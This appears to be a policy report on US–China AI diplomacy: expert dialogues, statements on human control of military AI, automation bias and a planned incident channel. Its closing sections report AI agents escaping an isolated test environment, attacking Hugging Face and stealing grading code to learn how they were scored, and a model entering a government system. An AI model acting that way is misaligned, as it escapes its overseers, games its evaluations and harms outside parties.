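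Nicholas Wheeler describes the deepest trust between leaders as an absence of risk calculation. This can save proven partners much effort, but it also makes a leader easy to deceive. In *The psychological logic of peace summits*, Holmes and Yarhi-Milo instead emphasise empathy, which they define as understanding another person's perspective and feelings without necessarily sympathising. A president could gain this understanding at a summit without giving up any precautions.

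### After the leaders leave

At their third meeting of the year, on 19 November 2026, Trump told Xi that they were "never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. But their governments were still arguing about AI chips and export controls. Even if Trump was right, his remark applies only until his term ends in January 2029.

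Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev did not pass automatically to his successor, George H. W. Bush, who spent the first months of 1989 reviewing American policy towards Moscow before committing himself. The missile inspections continued during the review and went on until 2001, ten years after Gorbachev lost power and the Soviet Union broke up. Inspectors had a treaty, a budget and a schedule, so their work did not depend on friendship between the new leaders. The Geneva AI talks under Biden produced nothing comparable, and they lapsed when he left office.

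A friendship between leaders can help create arrangements that outlast it. Reagan's confidence in Gorbachev probably made their missile treaty easier to finish and to defend at home. Trump and Xi have perhaps two years to use their rapport in the same way.

### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

Experts can keep meeting when leaders change, and sometimes when their governments are barely talking. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, and the conferences that followed were named after the village.

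The influence of such talks on missile defence is one of the best-studied cases. In the early 1960s Soviet leaders thought interceptors were obviously good because they would save lives. Many American scientists had come to fear that interceptors would fuel an arms race. If Belmar builds interceptors, Arden may fear that its missiles no longer deter an attack and build more missiles. Belmar then needs more interceptors, and both countries spend a fortune without becoming safer.

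Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann made this argument at a Pugwash conference in India in 1964. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced. A smaller group of American and Soviet scientists, organised by Paul Doty of Harvard, kept discussing the subject over the next few years.

When Robert McNamara put the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Kosygin still rejected it. A year later Moscow agreed to negotiate about defences as well as missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed each country only two defended sites.

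Drawing on Soviet memoirs and interviews, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists had carried the American argument to their own leaders. This is plausible because several of them advised the government and could explain the physics to people who trusted them. The timing also fits, since American scientists had been making the case to Soviet colleagues for years before Soviet leaders accepted it.

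But Soviet leaders had other reasons to change their minds. The interceptors around Moscow were expensive and could not have stopped a large attack. The United States announced its own missile defence in September 1967, so Soviet leaders could now expect a treaty to restrain their rival. The scientists probably helped them see the point of a limit sooner, but they seem unlikely to have signed if their own system had worked well.

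One American participant in Doty's group, Henry Kissinger, became national security adviser in 1969 and negotiated much of the treaty. Once the treaty was in force, each country could watch for large radars and launch sites by satellite, so neither had to rely on the scientists' friendships. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989. If any Soviet scientist in these talks objected to the radar, the objection did not stop the military from building it.

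### The unofficial AI talks

The longest-running of the well-known US–China dialogues on AI and security began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing run it. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led the early meetings. Each side has published project reports and three reports on terminology.

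The members' proposals are more specific than most communiqués. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggests that the two militaries notify each other of exercises involving AI, such as those with drone swarms. He also wants them to agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text on a crisis line is genuine, now that AI can imitate both.

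Kahl acknowledges that such steps have limits. A drone that uses AI can look exactly like one that doesn't, and inspections thorough enough to tell them apart might expose secrets that neither military would share.

Other dialogues include people who build AI. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, arranged the meetings.

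The International Dialogues on AI Safety are more public. They began in England in October 2023 and have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants listed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying or improving themselves without human approval and helping people make weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify.

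Any of this is hard to link to a government decision. Four months after the Beijing meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. Yao had access to the leadership, since Xi had sent him a published letter that June. But Chinese officials had been regulating AI for years, and no public document connects the committee's wording to the scientists' statement.

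Biden and Xi's promise in November 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons is a similar case. The subject suited the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but Washington had already adopted the principle for itself in 2022. Only Chinese records could show whether unofficial talks helped persuade Beijing.

The influence of unofficial talks is slightly easier to trace for the incident channel. In an essay written before the May 2026 summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recommended better communication about major AI incidents, and the two governments agreed to a channel in September. But experts outside the dialogue had proposed similar things, and anyone who knew about the Moscow hotline could have had the same idea. The unofficial talks at least ensured that people in both capitals had already discussed what such a channel might carry.

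Even people close to this work doubt that it can replace official contact. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan of the institution's China centre said it mattered to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He proposed sharing limited information about incidents at first, some of it already public, and adding more over time.

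### Whom the experts speak for

People who expect nothing from China are unlikely to spend seven years attending meetings with Chinese experts. Xiao writes that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI, but this describes the people who attend. Those who attend were also the more hopeful group in Kimmel's small poll. The mood of a dialogue is therefore a poor guide to the mood of either government. Paluck and colleagues found the same problem in studies of contact, where the people who sought it were less prejudiced to begin with.

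Organisers can reply that a few members with access to power are worth more to a dialogue than a representative sample. They can also invite sceptics. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI.

Critics also suspect that Chinese participants can say only what Beijing allows. Some of the participants' writing supports this suspicion. In a June 2026 essay, for example, Xiao asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" but asks nothing comparable of Beijing. But Soviet scientists faced tighter controls, and American arguments still reached the Soviet leadership partly through their reports to the authorities. A delegate who repeats the official position can still explain what Beijing means by it and take questions back to Beijing.

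Some Chinese participants go further. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua writes that many weapons nominally under human control give the human little real chance to intervene. He does not say whose weapons he means, but his statement is more candid than anything the two presidents have said on the subject.

Controls on what experts can say are less of a danger than sincere ignorance. Most Soviet diplomats probably knew little about Biopreparat. An AI researcher at a Chinese university may know just as little about what the Chinese military is building, as may an American professor about the Pentagon's work.

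Friendly experts don't command any forces, so their best chance of influence comes before a crisis, when officials need a draft, a definition or an introduction. Researchers at AI companies are closer to decisions about the technology than most Cold War physicists were, because their employers choose how to train and release the systems. If their managers agreed, they could act on a colleague's warning about a fault without waiting for a treaty.

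Experts can also measure things together. In 1986 an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site, in Kazakhstan. The Soviet government had suspended its tests and wanted the world to know it, so it had a reason to let them in. Still, the project showed that foreigners could monitor the site when the two governments had not agreed on how to do it.

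AI researchers could start with less permission, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. At the October event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to test systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. American and Chinese laboratories could each run the same test on the same published model and compare results. They would find out whether they could agree on what the model does without relying on each other's word, though they would learn nothing about secret military systems.

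## Joint statements on human control of military AI

Governments tell rivals very little about the AI in their weapons, but since 2023 they have issued several statements about how they intend to use it. In nearly all of them, they promise that people will stay in control. The United States and China have both made this promise, though seldom in the same words.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. About sixty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" that set no rules for any particular weapon.

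During the summit, the United States published a more detailed text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse the final version, from November 2023, agree to review whether AI weapons are lawful, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, test systems throughout their working lives and keep a way to switch them off. The declaration is not legally binding and gives no one inspection rights. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

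Two more summits followed, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In A Coruña only 35 of the 85 governments present backed the final text.

| Statement | United States | China | What it promises about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | They remain responsible for decisions made with AI |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Did not | Armed forces use AI within a responsible human chain of command |
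| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not | They control all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Lima, November 2024 | Affirmed | Affirmed | They control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not | Did not | They are responsible for AI-powered weapons |

The missing signatures are weak evidence about how either country uses AI. When the United States declined to sign in A Coruña, its own directive on autonomous weapons was still in force. The Trump administration had also refused to sign a declaration on civilian AI in Paris a year earlier, so it may have objected to international AI declarations in general. China tends to prefer the United Nations to summits that American allies organise. Even so, the number of signatures fell as the texts became more specific, which suggests that many countries signed in The Hague partly because the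 first text committed them to little.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They issued no joint document, but both governments' readouts recorded that the presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xiao calls the affirmation a "valuable precedent" because it showed that the two countries' security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of existential importance.

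Both presidents probably gave up very little by making the promise. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war, and few leaders would willingly hand over that power. AI is much more likely to affect what a leader hears in the minutes before deciding.

The Seoul text covered those minutes by calling for human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already adopted that phrase for themselves in 2022. China turned down the Seoul text and accepted the narrower Lima wording two months later. The difference in wording matters, though China may have objected to something else in the longer Seoul document.

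In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. A government could replace an officer like Petrov with software and still keep the Lima promise, as long as a person made the final decision, but that person might then have a few minutes to act on a warning that no human had questioned.

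Outsiders have almost no way to check even the narrow promise. Inspectors would have to examine a nuclear command system, which governments guard closely because an attacker could use what the inspectors learned. They would also have to return often, since programmers could change the software the day after a visit.

### What each government reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, and counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne quotes him giving three versions of the promise in one interview. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched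 without a human being involved".

Both countries would already have been violating the first version when he announced it, because their warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. A person would react too slowly. The last version is much looser. It would allow AI to choose every target in an attack once a general had ordered the attack.

China's account is different again. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions. It presents the AI remark as Xi's view, whereas it says "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Chinese officials choose such phrases carefully, so they probably meant to present the AI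 remark as less than an agreement.

Xi had already told Trump much the same thing at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). He may not have been thinking mainly of weapons. An AI system can also leave human control by escaping from the company that built it, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Bessent might have reported a general remark about runaway AI as a promise about military AI. Or Xi might have said more in private than his officials published. The public accounts fit both explanations.

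The meeting lasted about an hour, according to Ng. The presidents' public remarks and the Chinese readout also covered trade, Iran, drug trafficking and Taiwan, so the presidents can't have spent long discussing what "involved" means.

No joint text on military AI appears to exist, though the two presidents did issue a four-point statement with Vladimir Putin that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints it in full. The statement covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear war, but not AI. Its nuclear paragraph would have been a natural place for Russia to join the promise that Biden and Xi made in Lima. Putin may have refused, or nobody may have suggested it.

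As of early December, Beijing does not appear to have confirmed or denied Bessent's words. Its spokesmen tend to treat published readouts as the whole record. When a reporter asked on 23 November whether the three presidents had discussed Ukraine, Guo Jiakun replied that China had "released information" on the summit, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*. If the readouts are the whole record, Beijing made no public promise in Shenzhen about military decisions.

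An earlier disagreement about words is another reason for caution. In September the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Two months later Bessent used the new term, but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence".

The AI promise drew little outside reaction. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, asked for "much more than rhetoric" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). He was responding to the three-way declaration, but his complaint applies at least as well to the AI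 promise, which nobody had written down.

There is no sign so far that the promise has made Washington less careful. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. In the same interview, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Two official readings of human control

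The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for UN talks that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. They added that a commander can exercise judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

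One practical argument for the flexible wording is that a person with a rifle and a crew defending a ship from missiles need different amounts of time to think, so one fixed rule would not suit both. The directive also has some force inside the Pentagon, because senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before use. But those officials decide in private what is appropriate.

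China instead defines what it would forbid. Its 2022 paper for the same UN talks separated acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human intervention or control throughout its task, can't be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. China describes these features as belonging together, so a weapon that lacks one of them, such as one with an off switch, could escape the definition.

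Few generals would want the weapon that China describes, because it could attack their own troops and international law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A ban on it would therefore barely restrict China's military. China's category of acceptable weapons does require that humans be able to suspend the weapon at any time, which could be demanding for some drones. China has not explained how anyone would verify that a weapon meets this condition.

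Governments were still arguing about such definitions in the week of the Shenzhen summit. A conference on limits and bans for autonomous weapons, previewed in AFP's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), opened at the UN in Geneva on 16 November. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the existing rules contested and incomplete.

### A weapon that would pass both tests

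Suppose Belmar builds forty small armed drones to hunt Arden's mobile missile launchers. A colonel marks out a square thirty kilometres on each side, sets a two-hour time limit and selects "missile launcher" from a list of targets. The drones take off, search the square and attack whatever their software identifies as a launcher, without further human approval. The colonel can call them back by radio. Their software can't learn during the flight, and Belmar has tested it thoroughly.

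| Reading of human control | Do the drones comply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The US directive | Probably, after senior review | The colonel judged how, when, where and why to attack |
| China's definition of unacceptable weapons | Yes | The colonel can recall the drones, and they do not learn or kill at random |
| Bessent's last version | Yes | A person launched the operation |
| Xi's sentence in the readout | Probably | The drones do what their owners told them to do |
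| A person approves every target | No | Nobody sees a target before a drone hits it |

If one of Belmar's drones mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher and kills the driver, no person will have looked at the lorry first, but Belmar could still honestly report that its drones were under human control.

Arden could jam the radio ten minutes into the flight, and the colonel would then be unable to recall the drones for almost two hours. Whether the drones would then count as weapons that can't be stopped depends on whether the rule applies to their design or to what happens in battle. Neither the American directive's key phrase nor China's five features settles which reading is correct.

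Arden would learn little about any of this from watching, because a drone that waits for permission flies and explodes like one that doesn't. Wreckage might rule out remote approval. If a captured drone had no radio that could send pictures home, nobody could have approved its targets from a distance. But finding such a radio would not prove that anyone had used it, and operators might also be able to switch the drone's mode between flights.

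### The person who approves

Even if Belmar promises the strictest version, in which an officer approves every target, and intends to keep its promise, the officer may still approve whatever the computer recommends. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system despite good reason to doubt it.

In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or to an enemy. They then received advice, attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn varied the difficulty of the task and how they described the adviser's competence and testing.

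Participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new system might therefore move an army's operators from trusting it too little to trusting it too much. But the participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so trained soldiers might do better.

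Colin Holbrook and colleagues tried to make the stakes feel real in experiments published later in 2024. They first showed participants, who also weren't soldiers, pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then decided from brief images whether a target was an enemy and whether to fire. A robot commented on each choice, and they could then change their minds, but its comments were random. Participants were right about 70 percent of the time on their own, but only about half the time after hearing from the robot.

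Soldiers have made similar mistakes in war. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British inquiry found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

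Checking targets too quickly may do as much harm as trusting an AI system too much. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking each suspected militant in Gaza whom an AI system had marked as a target. Its sources said the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI in this way and said that analysts examined every target independently.

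In an invented case, Belmar's AI proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are mistakes. If officers check carefully, they catch 40 of the mistakes and Belmar attacks ten wrong targets, but if they hurry, they catch only ten and it attacks 40. Either way, the records list a person's approval for every strike, so inspectors with full access to them could confirm that Belmar had kept its word and still not know whether its officers had checked carefully.

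Careful checking also takes more time or more staff. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can check 1,000 targets in under six hours. At ten minutes per target, the same work takes almost seven days without sleep, and finishing just as quickly would take thirty times as many officers. Armies buy such systems largely because they are fast, and commanders under attack will be tempted to shorten the checks.

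Automation bias is a reason to distrust the phrase "a human was involved", but human review can still catch errors, as it did when Petrov correctly dismissed his computer's warning. Belmar could test its own officers by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many they reject. The 2023 Political Declaration already calls for training to reduce automation bias, which makes it more useful on this point than anything the two presidents have reportedly agreed.

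### What the statements can still do

Supporters of these statements hope that published principles will shape the rules that armed forces write for themselves, though they don't usually expect the statements to restrain a government that has decided to cheat. Japan, which endorsed the Political Declaration, recently made its own rules stricter. In November 2026, its defence ministry issued a new AI policy under which "humans bear ultimate command and responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *Japan Defence Ministry’s new AI vision vows more use, stresses human role* (2026). The previous policy had required only that humans be involved, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

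Bessent's account of Shenzhen uses roughly the wording that Japan has just replaced. Under Japan's new policy, an officer can ask who commands a system and who will answer for its mistakes, and the answer to both must be a person. An officer who merely presses a button would satisfy the old wording more easily than the new. But the policy also expands the use of AI to speed up decisions, which could leave officers less time for the judgment expected of them. And there is no evidence that international statements caused the change. Japan might have tightened its rules anyway, because public concern about the misuse of military AI was growing.

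Statements may also make some conduct harder to defend. Since Lima, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty except Russia have publicly accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Other governments can ask Russia why it has not, but they cannot make it answer, and a Russian promise would be no easier to check than a Chinese one. Still, an official in one of the other four who proposed automating the decision to use nuclear weapons would have to argue for breaking a promise their own leaders had made.

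The same record gives a government grounds for complaint. If American intelligence found that China was testing a system to launch nuclear weapons without a human order, Washington could cite China's Lima readout. It might hesitate, because revealing the evidence could expose a spy or an intercepted message. Washington would have less to cite if the system controlled conventional weapons, and Beijing could accurately reply that its Shenzhen readout contains no promise about military decisions.

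A written statement would fix that with little effort. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they intend to keep humans involved in military decisions, they could publish one sentence, in English and Chinese, that specifies which decisions they mean and whether a person must see a target before a weapon strikes it.

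## The US–China AI talks and the incident channel

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments each issued a short text on a new AI dialogue and an incident channel, but they have published no joint text on military AI. By early December, neither had said publicly who would answer a warning or announced that the first scheduled round of talks had taken place.

### One day in Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American one.

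Beijing's choice of Yang, whose job was managing relations with the United States, fits McGuire's complaint that China sent diplomats to meet technical experts. But Chhabra and Center were policy officials too. That lends some support to the Asia Society's view that the American side also lacked expertise, though they may have brought specialists with them.

The delegations issued no joint text. The White House reported that the American delegation had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while Beijing reported that the Chinese delegation had objected to American restrictions. The two sides set no date for a second round, and none took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

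Biden and Xi still agreed in Lima that November on human control of nuclear weapons. But that agreement required only one sentence and the two leaders' approval. To set up a warning system, officials have to settle who calls whom and about what, which is hard to do in a single day.

### From Beijing to New York

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

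The next talks were part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 24 September China's commerce ministry called these talks the two countries' first dialogue on AI. The ministry was presumably not counting the earlier talks in Geneva.

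An advantage of moving the AI talks from diplomats to economic officials is that He Lifeng and Scott Bessent have more authority than the delegates in Geneva had, since they meet often and have direct access to their presidents. But neither is an expert on AI models, and both also have to negotiate tariffs.

Bessent told CNBC the next day that he had agreed with He on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI incidents, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, such as runaway AI agents and non-state hackers. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management, not its agents, for the break-in at Hugging Face that July, and said AI laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

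Trump sounded less interested. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). This public position is compatible with the private diplomacy, although Roytburg saw a gap between them. A warning line does not limit what American companies can build, which may be why Trump was willing to accept it.

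### Two texts from Washington

The White House published its account of the summit, *Fact Sheet* (2026), late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
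| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The accounts match closely, which is good evidence that the two governments agreed on this much. They clearly worked from the same draft and differed mainly over what to call the technology.

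The Chinese text does not use "super intelligence", the term the White House said both leaders had adopted. In November, Xinhua's readout of the Shenzhen meeting used "super intelligence" when reporting what Trump wanted and "artificial intelligence" when reporting what Xi said. Chinese officials seem to treat the new term as Trump's.

The difference is harmless if the two terms mean the same thing, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system that would far outperform people at almost everything. Suppose a simple AI program sends two freight trains down the same track near the Chinese border. Beijing might consider that an AI incident and expect a warning, while an American official might honestly think that no superintelligence was involved.

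China has also tied the dialogue to its wider relationship with Washington. On 28 September a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide. He replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also called the talks "integral to" the two presidents' vision of strategic stability. Talks that signal good relations are easy to suspend when relations worsen, as China showed when it suspended its military dialogues in 2022.

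### What the November talks were meant to cover

Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the incident channel would be direct.

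EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the Chinese government had published no such list. The best guide to China's agenda is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The article cites people on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been short in September, so the two governments planned to take up specifics in November.

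The article lists three subjects. The two sides would first discuss how to classify AI risks, including which ones count as "major". They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what to do if one side failed to report. Finally, they would make AI part of wider exchanges that gave more countries a voice.

Incident reporting was the most likely subject for progress because both agendas include it. But the Chinese list goes further than anything Bessent said in public, because it would attach some consequence to a failure to report. It is hard to know how serious Beijing is about this, since the sources are anonymous and a government can safely propose a strict rule if it expects the other side to refuse. Beijing might also want such a rule because American companies build the most advanced models, so the most serious early incidents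 may well involve American models.

Bessent emphasized testing models before release more. A Chinese delegation might suspect that an exchange on testing would mainly help Washington learn what Chinese models can do, and an American delegation might have the same worry about Beijing.

### Did the November round take place?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Beijing Daily, the spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, without naming it. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date, EconoTimes reported.

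Bessent had said the Americans would make "super intelligence" a focus of their talks with China during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, joined by He Lifeng, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and two other senior Communist Party officials. Xinhua's readout includes Xi's remark that AI must stay under human control but mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the incident channel.

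Bessent returned with the understanding about humans in military decisions, but Trump claimed a broader agreement. On 20 November, he told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. The Chinese readout includes no such agreement. According to the readout, Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks, and Trump said they should cooperate more on super intelligence.

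On 24 November, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as "set for November". By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that a separate round had happened, who attended or what it decided.

Two explanations are plausible. Bessent and He may have covered AI in Shenzhen, and both governments may regard that as the promised exchange. The September texts required only an exchange of views, so an hour's conversation would be enough. Or the round may have been delayed because the summit took up the officials' time. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their teams' communication "must keep up", which might be a mild complaint about slow follow-through on several subjects. Either way, there is no public sign that the two sides settled the questions on the Chinese list.

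### What is public about the channel

The public facts about the incident channel fit in a small table.

| Question | What officials have said in public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers? | Nothing | The office in each capital, and whether it works at night |
| What counts as an incident? | A "serious" one involving a country's own models | Military AI, published models, harm in other countries |
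| How fast must a warning come? | "Swiftly", in Bessent's account | A deadline, and when it starts to run |
| What must it contain? | Nothing | Technical details, names, evidence |
| What happens next? | Nothing | A reply, help, an inquiry, a penalty for silence |

It is also unclear whether the channel works yet. The governments agreed in September to establish it, and in November Bessent was still saying that the two countries were setting it up.

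The most serious gap may be the lack of a designated office to answer calls. Bessent and He negotiated the channel, but a treasury secretary is unlikely to answer an overnight call about a computer intrusion. In Washington, the call could go to the White House, the Commerce Department's testing centre or the agency that protects civilian networks. These offices might react differently, because officials who deal with espionage tend to suspect it. China has the same problem, and its foreign ministry would not name the department in charge of the dialogue.

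Nobody has defined a serious incident either. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Because the victim was Australian and the harm apparently small, Washington could reasonably think the incident did not concern Beijing. But a Chinese official trying to judge how often American models escape would want to know about it.

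Models that anyone can download raise another problem. If criminals in a third country alter a Chinese model and the altered model attacks an American port, it is unclear whether it still counts as China's. Beijing might also know less about the attack than the port's engineers do.

The lack of a deadline matters because even well-designed rules can be slow. A California law passed in 2025 gave AI developers up to fifteen days to tell the state about critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. Fifteen days may suit a regulator who wants a careful account, but a report that late would be useless to a foreign government trying to decide whether it is under attack.

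Agreeing on what happens after a warning may be harder than any of this. In an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no shared idea of how to respond. He fears that one side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack. A warning might even increase that risk. If Washington reports that American AI agents are loose on the internet, Beijing could disconnect its networks from American ones, and Washington might read that as preparation for a cyberattack.

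### A warning about Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of incident the US and China might have had to discuss through the channel. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, where Chinese companies also publish models.

METR, an independent evaluator, investigated that August. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers on 19 July and retrieved private grading code.

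No AI incident channel existed then. If one had, Washington might have wanted to tell Beijing four things, but it could not have known them all at once.

| Statement | Who would know first | When Washington could honestly make it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Once the company detected the intrusion and reported it |
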